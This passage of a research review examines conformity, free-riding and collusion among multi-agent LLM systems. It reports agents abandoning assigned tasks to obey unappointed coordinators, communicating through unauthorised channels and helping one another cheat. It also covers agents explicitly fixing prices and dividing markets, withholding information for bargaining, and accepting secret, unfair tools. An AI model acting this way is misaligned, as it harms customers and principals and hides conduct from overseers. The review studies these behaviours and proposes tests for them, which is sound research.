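Mansuri and colleagues counted an agent as withholding whenever it stated the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round, so the withholding rate includes agents that had just changed their minds because of new evidence. The model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start because it leaves out evidence sharing, and most of those recoveries happened when private clues reached the group.

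### The pull of more capable agents

Agents may also defer to agents running on stronger models. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 debates on five topics, including the death penalty and basic income. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running GPT-4o named the debater it found most persuasive. The researchers varied the number of debaters on each side and the size of the models they ran on. The middle columns show how often the neutral agent sided with the debaters named first.

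| Debaters | When they argued for the proposal | When they argued against it | If the neutral agent had picked a debater at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large models against one large | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| One large against one small | 74% | 60% | 50% |
| One large against two small | 66% | 58% | 33% |
| Two large against one small | 83% | 74% | 67% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the neutral agent followed both the majority and the more capable side, but the evidence for capability is much stronger. The neutral agent named one of three debaters, so a random choice would favour the pair over the single opponent two-thirds of the time. A pair of large models did no better than that, while a single large model facing two small ones won nearly twice as often as the one-third expected by chance.

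This doesn't show that the neutral agent deferred, because larger models may make better arguments. Swapping the debaters' labels while keeping their arguments the same would separate deference from persuasion. The topics also have no agreed right answer, so the debates can't show whether siding with the stronger model was warranted. The researchers randomised the speaking order, so their results don't measure the advantage of going first.

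In a group of agents, a stronger model's answers deserve extra weight only on questions where it is more often right. A small model that has tested a piece of code may be more reliable about it than a large one that has only read the description.

### Did training as subagents teach agents to obey?

Some agents on the July 2026 message board abandoned their own tasks and took orders from coordinators that nobody had appointed. Anderson writes that OpenAI, which was testing the agents, believes subagent training was an important reason they deferred to others. In this training, a model learns to carry out work for an orchestrator. The explanation is plausible because a subagent earns its reward by following another agent's instructions and may never meet an orchestrator in training that it should refuse.

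OpenAI's published claim is narrower. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident and concedes that the company's agents are "not thoroughly discerning" about their collaborators. It doesn't attribute this to subagent training, though it does trace the agents' habit of communicating through unauthorised channels to multi-agent training.

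In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI says its models learn to launch a few subagents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information through an official tool. It believes this taught the models that collaboration is useful, and that they then began to collaborate where no tool was available. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These figures show that the agents communicated differently, but they don't measure whether the agents became more obedient.

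In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report a researcher's remark that training agents to collaborate could explain why they treated other agents' requests as instructions. Testing this explanation was outside the scope of their investigation.

There are at least two other explanations. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat, so following a coordinator could help them do that. And since chat software usually puts other agents' messages where a user's instructions normally go, a model might obey those messages even without any subagent training.

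To test directly whether subagent training causes deference, experimenters could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one learns to work as a subagent. An agent with no authority would then ask each copy to drop its task for one that brings it no benefit. If subagent training causes deference, the copy that had it should comply more often. Sending the same request from an appointed orchestrator would show whether the model has learned to defer to other agents in general or only to one in that role.

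Anderson suggests comparing companies. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, so it would help to know whether Anthropic uses similar training. This is a weaker test because the companies' models differ in many other ways. Anderson would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if the models had learned it as a general strategy for getting results.

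OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. These exercises should separate instructions from information. An agent that learns to distrust everything an unfamiliar colleague posts would be better at resisting unauthorised instructions, but it would also ignore that colleague when it alone holds the decisive fact.

### Private answers, dissenters and track records

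Collecting private answers before discussion prevents cascades, because early speakers can't influence the answers that others give. It helps much less with hidden profiles. In Mansuri and colleagues' hardest tasks, all five agents had reason to favour the wrong candidate, so a vote on their private answers would have been unanimous and wrong. The software should collect the agents' private facts as well as their answers, and post both before discussion starts.

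Another common proposal is to assign one agent to disagree. By the weighting rule, the objection itself should carry no weight, because the agent is equally likely to object whether the group is right or wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. An assigned dissenter therefore helps only if it finds evidence that the others can check. Real dissent does help human groups with hidden profiles, according to research that Mansuri and colleagues cite, but they found little sign in their own logs that disagreement alone makes agents reconsider. When they shuffled the amount of dissent that agents had faced, reconsideration proved to rise in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. Similarly, in Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a dissenter with a wrong answer did little to protect a model from its peers' influence.

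Asking every agent for the strongest fact against its own choice may work better. In the hiring task, one round of this would produce the seven-to-four count for the right candidate. In their honesty instruction, Mansuri and colleagues asked agents to state their real answer but did not specify which notes to share. The instruction increased the gain from discussion, but the reasoning models still withheld more than their critical rate.

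Track records would let a group use the ideal weights, but they take time to build. If an agent has been right on nine of ten questions, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 55% to above 99%. At the low end, it should get less weight than one colleague who is right 60% of the time, and at the high end it should outweigh more than ten such colleagues. Agents have an advantage over people because copies of a model can share a record. A thousand graded answers from other instances are good evidence of a new instance's accuracy, as long as the questions are similar and the new instance has the same tools and information.

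A good record does not by itself give an agent authority to issue orders. The software should check for that authority in a list of permissions that the principal controls and the agents cannot edit. A message that merely claims authority, however urgent, should not change what the receiving agent is allowed to do.

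## Free-riding and loafing: leaving the effort to others

An agent may also agree with its colleagues because it has left the work to them. In the password review, C posted "Agreed" without opening the file. Three different things could explain this:

- **Free-riding** is a choice that pays. C saves its own budget and still benefits from the review that the others carry out.
- **Social loafing** is a drop in effort compared with what C would do alone, whether or not C gains from it.
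- **The bystander effect** is a failure to act because others could. C notices that nobody has tested expired links, but three other agents can see the same gap, so it does nothing.

Free-riding, loafing and the bystander effect each call for a different test. If C is free-riding, changing what it gains from the review should change how much it does. To detect loafing, an experimenter has to compare C's work in the group with its work alone. In a bystander effect, how much C does must depend on the number of other agents that could act.

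### What groups do to people's effort

In 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that people pulling a rope together pull less than the sum of what each can pull alone. Some of this loss comes from bad timing. In 1979, the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated timing from effort by having students shout as loudly as they could, sometimes in a group and sometimes alone while believing that others were shouting too. Students made 82% as much noise when they believed one other person was shouting with them as when they knew they were alone, and 74% as much when they believed five others were. Real groups of six reached 36% of their members' combined solo output, so lower effort explained less than half of their loss.

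Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 such studies in a 1993 meta-analysis and found a moderate loafing effect across many kinds of task. People loafed less when others could judge their individual output, when the task mattered to them, when they expected their colleagues to do badly, and when nobody else could contribute what they could.

In the best-known bystander experiment, from 1968, John Darley and Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the victim fell silent, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

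### Why an agent might hold back

The causes of loafing that Karau and Williams identified mostly concern incentives and expectations, which can apply to agents even though agents don't tire. Nobody observed free-riding on the July 2026 message board, so it isn't inevitable in a large group.

An agent with a limited token budget has a reason to let others read the long files, and it may also rely on their checks. Suppose three other reviewers each catch 80% of flaws independently. Together they miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of all flaws. An equally good fourth reviewer would catch 80% of those, which raises the share of flaws caught by only 0.64 percentage points. Skipping the review therefore seems sensible to the fourth reviewer, but the same argument applies to each of the other three, and copies of one model are likely to follow it at the same time.

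Training is another possible cause. If developers reward short answers, or give every agent in a team the same reward, an agent can learn to do little. Models may also learn to free-ride from human writing, which includes many accounts of people who do little work in group projects. This last cause is hard to test because the same writing includes game theory that presents free-riding as rational, and either source could produce the behavior.

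### Four agents and a common pot

Economists study free-riding with the public goods game. Suppose four agents each receive 20 units and decide how much to put in a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each one gave. An agent that gives *c* units therefore ends up with

20 − *c* + 1.6 × (total given)/4

Each unit given returns 1.6/4, or 0.4, to the giver, who loses 0.6. The other three gain 0.4 each.

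| Agents that give all 20 units | Payoff of each giver | Payoff of each agent that gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | none |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

An agent gains 12 units by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them, whatever the others do. If all four keep their units, each ends up with 20 instead of 32. Contributing increases an agent's own total only if the multiplier is larger than the number of players, so with a fixed multiplier, the gain from keeping the units grows with the group.

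### Early reasoning models in the game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with the same endowment and multiplier. Each round, the agents first chose between two groups, one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The agents couldn't talk, but they saw what everyone had given, under labels that changed every round. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in a round if it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

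| Model | Average gift out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

None of the four models without built-in reasoning free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. The results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests, because o3-mini with medium reasoning never free-rode. Also, two of the three models with high free-riding rates were run only once.

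Whether the free-riders did anything wrong is also debatable, because the prompt gave the agents no goal. o1-mini once explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct if only its own payoff counts. Llama justified giving everything partly by claiming that larger contributions raise the giver's payoff. In a pot shared by seven, a token returns only 0.23 to the giver, so this is false unless rewards from the others make up the difference. Some of the cooperation may have depended on an arithmetic error that a better model would correct.

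### Newer models differ by developer

Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning leads to free-riding. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas, which pose the same problem for two players, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate.

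Some newer models have the opposite problem and contribute even when it isn't worthwhile. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect a total of 120. If the group fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a stated probability. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if that probability exceeds one half. Four of the five models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave about a fair share at every risk above zero, and four gave even at zero risk. Several could identify the better strategy when asked separately, but kept giving the same amount. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its share at high risk.

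When the prompt told agents that only their own payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk. A principal who tells an agent to conserve its own budget may likewise lead it to contribute less to its team. Models can also respond to a partner's behavior. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones.

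Comparisons between agents and people should go beyond the first round of a game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that 8 of 11 models began a public goods game by contributing about as much as people do, but their contributions did not then decline as people's do. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups. It lowered them in 4 of the 9 models where the researchers could make the comparison, so designers shouldn't assume that punishment will make agents contribute more.

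### When any agent could act

A failure to act can also be a strategic choice. The payoffs in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) include a version of the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough for the whole group. A volunteer gets 0, everyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers, and everyone gets −5 if nobody does. Let *q* be the probability that none of the other agents volunteers. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 1 − 6*q*, so an agent is indifferent between waiting and volunteering when *q* is 1/6. If *n* agents all volunteer independently with the probability that produces this *q*, nobody acts with probability

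(1/6)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

The chance that nobody helps is 2.8% for two agents, 9.2% for four and 13.7% for ten, so it rises with the number of potential helpers even though every agent calculates correctly. Copies of one model could do much worse. In the group of four, each agent volunteers 45% of the time, so if all four always made the same choice, nobody would help 55% of the time.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this effect. Each model had to trace an identifier through three linked facts buried in log entries, and the prompt always included a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. No other agents took part. Each model was only told that named auditors would check its answer and correct any errors. When the prompt mentioned two or more auditors, it added that they had already agreed on the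 wrong identifier.

With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% when the surrounding text came from software issues, and from 98% to 9% when it came from ordinary conversations. Gemini's fell to between 59% and 83%, and Claude's hardly changed. But announcing a single auditor, who endorsed no answer, changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Most of the drop therefore came from the announced agreement, so the result looks more like conformity than the bystander effect.

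Two other findings support the same conclusion. In most cases accuracy was lowest with two auditors and recovered somewhat with three or five, whereas it should have kept falling if a larger audience diluted responsibility. The "loafing rate" that Shehata and Li report is also the share of answers that adopted the wrong identifier, not a measure of work. On software issues with five auditors, GPT-5.4 still cited much of the right evidence but answered correctly only 37% of the time. In those cases it seems to have done the work and then discarded the result.

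The ninth combination, GPT-5.4 with conversational text, is the best candidate for a real bystander effect. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned just one auditor. It adopted the wrong identifier only 7% of the time, so it mostly failed to complete the task at all. This deserves a follow-up that varies the number of auditors and gives none of them an opinion.

### Lazy agents in joint training

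The clearest evidence that agents learn to contribute little comes from training several agents together. Developers often reward such a team only for its final result, so they have to work out how much each agent's actions contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a "lazy agent" problem that researchers knew about before they trained language models this way. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments mostly interfere with the first agent's work and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive.

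Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same problem in a pair of agents that took turns solving mathematics problems. The first planned and the second carried out the steps. Both ran on the same weights with different instructions. After training, the second agent often returned a blank message or copied the planner. The pair's score on a set of test problems fell slightly, from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after.

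To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and checked how much the probabilities of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the second agent's influence shrank markedly afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a term in the training formula that divides each run's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn gets half of the signal in the shorter run and a quarter in the longer one. Runs with blank or copied messages tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced them more strongly. This argument works only for successful runs; in failed runs, the same division should discourage short runs more strongly, although Zhang and colleagues state the reverse. Removing the term reduced the laziness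 but did not end it. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6, and a fuller method that also rewarded influential steps raised it to 78.4.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes crediting each agent with how much it improves the team's result. Suppose a planner and a checker solve 75% of problems together, 74% without the checker's messages, and 40% without the planner's. A shared reward would give both agents the same credit, while this method would credit the planner with 35 percentage points and the checker with 1.

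The method works less well when agents duplicate one another's work. If two reviewers find the same flaw, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit, and training could teach both to stop looking. The Shapley value, an alternative from game theory, averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. Each reviewer adds everything when joining first and nothing when joining second, so each gets half the credit.

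### How a team handles a bad member

A team may be able to cope with a member that doesn't do its part. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using 720 three-minute games of Overcooked. Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini had assigned jobs and a shared chat, and in most games a hidden prompt made one of them misbehave about 30% of the time. That agent promised one thing and did another, took over its colleagues' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. None of the misbehaving agents simply idled, so the study covers loafing only indirectly, most closely through the broken promises.

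The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the other three for monitoring their teammates. The mild instructions were to point out bottlenecks, and the strong ones were to identify the agent responsible and confront it. The first two columns of figures come from games with mild instructions.

| Bad member | Games in which a colleague blamed it | Games in which one message blamed it and explained the problem | Soups, mild monitoring | Soups, strong monitoring |
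|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes others' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Blame alone did little good. Teams recovered most clearly from broken promises, where messages most often combined blame with an explanation (for example, that the tomatoes were already in the pot). When ingredients were misplaced, agents often repeated the same order instead. Heo and colleagues conclude that combining the two is what allows a team to recover, but broken promises were also the easiest problem to see, which may explain both the better messages and the better recovery.

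The hidden prompt fixed the bad member's actions, so the others could not persuade it to behave better. In the games with broken promises, agents used almost half of their corrective messages to say they would do something themselves. Covering for a colleague gets the soup made, but with a real free-rider it would also remove any reason to change.

Strong monitoring reduced healthy teams' output by three soups because agents interrupted their work to accuse one another of ordinary delays. It increased output by 2.1 soups in teams with a bad member that misplaced ingredients. At those rates, strong monitoring raises average output only if more than 59% of teams contain such a member (3.0/5.1), and few companies should expect that many.

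### Was it effort that fell?

Most of these experiments measure what an agent gave or answered, not its effort. Contributions in a public goods game directly measure free-riding, but an agent can think as hard about giving nothing as about giving everything.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply the rope-pulling effect to agents' answers. They measure how varied a team's answers are and convert this into an effective number of agents. Thirty debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B counted as about 1.2 agents on hard multiple-choice questions. On mathematics problems, they counted as about 1.8 after debating, but about 6 when each agent only reconsidered its own answer. These results are evidence of lost diversity rather than loafing, because a team whose members all worked hard and reached the same correct answer would get the lowest possible score.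 On the mathematics problems, debate also corrected more individual answers than it spoiled.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) measures help directly. Ten copies of a model needed pieces of information that others held, and they lost nothing by sending a piece. All had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Teams running o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, and o3-mini teams completed 50%. When the software answered every request automatically, both exceeded 90%, so they were able to ask for information and finish tasks. Over a third of o3's private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

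Since withholding saved nothing, this isn't free-riding in the strict sense. Not every failure to send shows unwillingness, either. In the ordinary version, o3-mini sent truthful replies equal to 95% of the requests it received, but its team's output fell to 17% of the maximum when the software requested every missing piece automatically. The number of requests may have overwhelmed the model.

A direct test of loafing would copy the shouting experiment. An agent would get the same file to review each time and be told that zero, one or five others were reviewing it too, but it would not see their opinions. The experimenter would count the files it opened, the tests it ran, the tokens it used for reasoning and the flaws it found. None of the studies above made this comparison. There is good evidence that some agents free-ride in games and learn to be passive in joint training, but little evidence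 so far that an ordinary working agent tries less hard because others are doing the same task.

### Making each contribution visible

Among people, loafing largely disappears when others can identify each person's output. The evidence that this holds for agents is weaker. In the public goods game, o1-mini free-rode even though everyone could see the contributions, but the agents' labels kept changing, so none could build a reputation.

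Yadav and colleagues instead removed public system messages, the display of each agent's revenue and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some models may compete when revenue is public, while others may use the information to coordinate. Because the researchers removed three things at once, hiding revenue may not have caused these changes. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output.

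Free-riding also depends on which results are rewarded. In the game that Huynh and colleagues studied, whoever gives less always has a higher expected payoff than others in the same group, unless a catastrophe is certain to wipe out everyone's savings. The researchers used the measured payoffs to simulate six agents copying whoever earned more. The model that gave the least became more common, and groups succeeded less often. With 30 agents mixing at random, the model that gave exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. A company that keeps the agents with the best individual results could therefore select free-riders, especially if it compares agents only with their own teammates.

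It seems safer to show individual contributions to the principal than to the other agents. In the password review, the software could attach a log of files opened and tests run to each approval, and refuse to count the approval if the log is empty. Giving each reviewer a separate part of the code would also remove the excuse that someone else will check it. Token counts alone would be a poor measure of contribution, because an agent rewarded for tokens could write more. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) uses tokens to gauge agents' workload, and some of its teams wrote large amounts of code but still failed to complete their tasks.

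## Collusion: coordinating against a principal, a rival or the public

Unlike free-riders, who weaken their group, colluding agents may work together very well, but in a way that harms others. Sellers who keep prices high together, for example, have to share plans and keep promises, just as a good team does.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion requires joint conduct, a gain for the agents or their goal, and a cost to someone they should be serving or competing with.

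Agents act jointly if each acts as it does because of how it expects the others to respond. Two sellers who both charge $2 because their supplies cost almost $2 aren't acting jointly. They are if each charges $3 only because it expects the other to do the same, and to start a price war if undercut. Most cooperation leaves somebody worse off, so harm alone doesn't make it collusion. Two agents that improve their employer's product together may take customers from a rival, but that is fair competition.

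When sellers charge equal prices without talking to each other, the case is hard to judge because either joint conduct or ordinary competition can produce those prices. Customers who see only the prices can't tell which did.

Collusion is easier to judge when two agents cover for each other. Suppose reviewer B approves C's untested code, and C later approves B's. If each does so because it expects the other to return the favour, they are colluding. Both finish sooner, but the principal doesn't get the two reviews it asked for, even if the code happens to be sound. If B and C would have approved anyone's code, they are careless rather than colluding. To tell the difference, an experimenter could have C reject B's next change and see whether B becomes stricter with C.

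Agents may also cooperate helpfully without permission. Two agents with separate tasks might swap notes in a file that nobody told them to use. If this harms no one, it isn't collusion, though the principal may still want to forbid it. The same exchange becomes collusion if the principal needed the agents to work separately, for example to test what each could do alone. This was the problem with the agents that helped one another cheat in July 2026.

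### Explicit, unprompted and attempted collusion

Collusion is explicit if the agents state an agreement, and tacit if they only watch and respond to one another's conduct. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, add definitions for teams that are supposed to cooperate. They describe each agent as if it maximised

(1 − λ) × (the team's goal) + λ × (a smaller group's goal)

λ ranges from 0, for an agent that serves only the team, to 1, for an agent that serves only the smaller group. The researchers compare the λ that the prompt implies with the λ that the agents' behaviour suggests. The agents don't calculate it themselves. Collusion is unprompted if the prompt implies 0 but the behaviour suggests more. It is attempted, or "on paper", if the prompt implies more than 0 but the behaviour suggests about 0, perhaps because the plan failed.

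In practice, the researchers look at messages and actions separately:

| | Actions favour the group | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Messages show collusion | direct collusion | attempted collusion |
| Messages do not | hidden collusion | none found |

To score actions, they calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. A group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its own. If two colluders have an average regret of 1 point and their teammates have an average of 3, the colluders' advantage is 2. The advantage doesn't measure intent, so it also rises when two honest agents plan better than the rest.

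### When a price agreement holds

Sellers can't enforce an illegal price agreement in court, so it lasts only if each does better by keeping it. Suppose *n* sellers have the same costs, and customers always buy from the cheapest, splitting equally if prices tie. At the agreed price, the sellers earn a total profit of Π per round, or Π/*n* each. A seller that charges a penny less takes almost all of Π for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so nobody makes a profit in later rounds.

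Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping the agreement is worth

Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(*n*(1 − δ))

Cheating is worth about Π, so the agreement holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, agree to charge 15, and split 300 customers equally. Each earns 500 per round, while a seller who slightly undercuts the others earns almost 1,500 once. Undercutting is more profitable if the discount factor δ is 0.6, because keeping the agreement is then worth 1,250, but not if δ is 0.7, when keeping it is worth 1,667.

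A cheat earns more if the others are slow to notice. If they take *k* rounds, the minimum δ, by the same calculation, is (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*k*).

| Sellers | Others react after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Agreements are therefore harder to sustain among many sellers, and easier when a public list shows every price cut immediately. The condition covers when an agreement can last, but not whether sellers will reach one. It also assumes that no seller knows which round is the last. If sellers know, nothing deters cheating in that round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

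### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game of this kind. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. Dividing up the market limits competition even without an agreement on price.

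This is explicit collusion, since the agents stated an agreement that raised their profits at their customers' expense. Nobody told them to collude, although the goal of maximising profit gave them a reason to. The game shows that agents readily make such agreements. It doesn't show that eight of them can keep one, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the agreements lasted.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't establish it. When sellers have the same costs and customers choose the cheapest, fierce competition also leads to equal prices, at or just above cost. If the wholesale price is 10, matching at 10.01 is competition, but matching at 15 probably isn't. Anthropic doesn't say what the matched prices were.

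Suppose they did match at 15, each having worked out on its own that charging 14.99 would make the others cut their prices too. Staying at 15 would then be each agent's best response to the others. Economists would also call it tacit collusion, because the expected retaliation keeps the price up. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has for over a century tried to keep prices fair by banning secret deals. That approach is less suited to cases like this one, where the agents may not have made a deal.

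An experimenter could learn more by adding a scripted seller that cuts its price for one round and then restores it. A seller that maximizes only its current-round profit would undercut any high price it saw. A seller that copies the lowest price would follow the scripted seller's price down and back up. Members of a tacit cartel would keep their prices low for a while to punish the cut, then return to the old level.

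### What shared weights add

Copies of one model tend to choose the same price without any communication. They may also find it easier to keep prices high, because a seller profits from undercutting only if the others don't do it at the same time. Suppose that whenever one copy undercuts, all the others do so in the same round with probability *s*. The seller then takes the whole market with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise gets only its usual share. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes

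δ ≥ 1 − 1/(*n* − (*n* − 1)*s*)

For eight sellers, the minimum δ falls from 0.875 when *s* is 0 to 0.78 when *s* is 0.5 and 0.41 when *s* is 0.9. It is zero when *s* is 1, because no copy can undercut alone.

This applies only if each agent considers that its copies will decide as it does. If it treats the others' prices as fixed, it will undercut them, and so will every copy, much as Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another in the prisoner's dilemma.

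Hiding the listings would help separate the effect of the copies' similarity from the effect of seeing one another's prices. If copies still charge the same high price with the listings hidden, the cause is their similarity, and banning communication won't help customers. Running the game with models from different developers would show whether a mixed market lowers the price.

### Giving two teammates a private channel

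Nakamura and colleagues studied collusion within teams. The agents discussed how to divide work, such as software tickets or hospital resources, and then each chose what to do. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting what it was for, and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. In another version, the researchers also told the pair to maximise their own joint reward.

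| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models where the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models where the message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence of unprompted collusion, because about half of the 19 would show some increase by chance. Averaged over all models, the pair's advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. GPT-4.1-mini's increase was statistically significant over 50 paired runs, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

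The message score did rise reliably, by 0.51 points on average. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as mostly "attempted", although their own definition of attempted collusion requires a prompt that favours the smaller group. The scores were also low. On one of the three scales they averaged, a 1 means very weak hints of collusion and a 2 means coordination that could be normal. Most principals would welcome a sample message from the private channel, in which one agent claims a task that suits it and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

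The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Two agents that can talk more may coordinate better even if everyone can read what they write, so testing the pair with an additional public channel would help separate the two effects.

The results are clearer for agents instructed to collude. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage while the whole system performed about as well as usual. A principal who checked only the total result would have missed the collusion. Groups made up only of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little.

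When colluders claimed authority or traded favours to influence their teammates, their own regret sometimes more than doubled, because both colluders went for the same task. Presenting poor choices to teammates as helpful advice worked more consistently. In a test with Kimi-K2, a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward gave the pair a larger advantage than prompts that encouraged deception. Auditing the private channel and checking the colluders' claims against independent information each reduced collusion significantly.

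### Offering agents a secret advantage

In that experiment, the researchers gave agents the private channel, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to have one. They used two four-player games. One was Cleanup, the game about apples and a polluted river, and the other was Liar's Bar, in which players put cards face down, say what they are, and may challenge the previous player's claim. The researchers offered one player either a private channel or strategic hints, to share with one partner of its choice. They described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and it worked only if the partner also accepted.

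Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer still described the tool as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Claude's original refusals are weak evidence of a concern for fairness, because in the same test it also refused useful tools that were open to every player.

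The assigned goal and the apparent source of the offer affected some models. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 100% of the time when instructed to maximise survival and points, and 14% of the time otherwise. Its acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52% when the offer no longer appeared to come from the game's designer. Most of the models that accepted the channel did so just as readily without that attribution, even though an offer from the designer can reasonably look like permission.

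Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer models with the Liar's Bar offers:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

These models usually refused when the offer called the tool unfair, except for Opus 5 when offered the channel and GPT-5.6 Sol when offered the hints. Neutral wording removed most refusals. The rates under neutral wording are probably more relevant in practice, since someone who wants an agent to join a scheme is unlikely to call it unfair.

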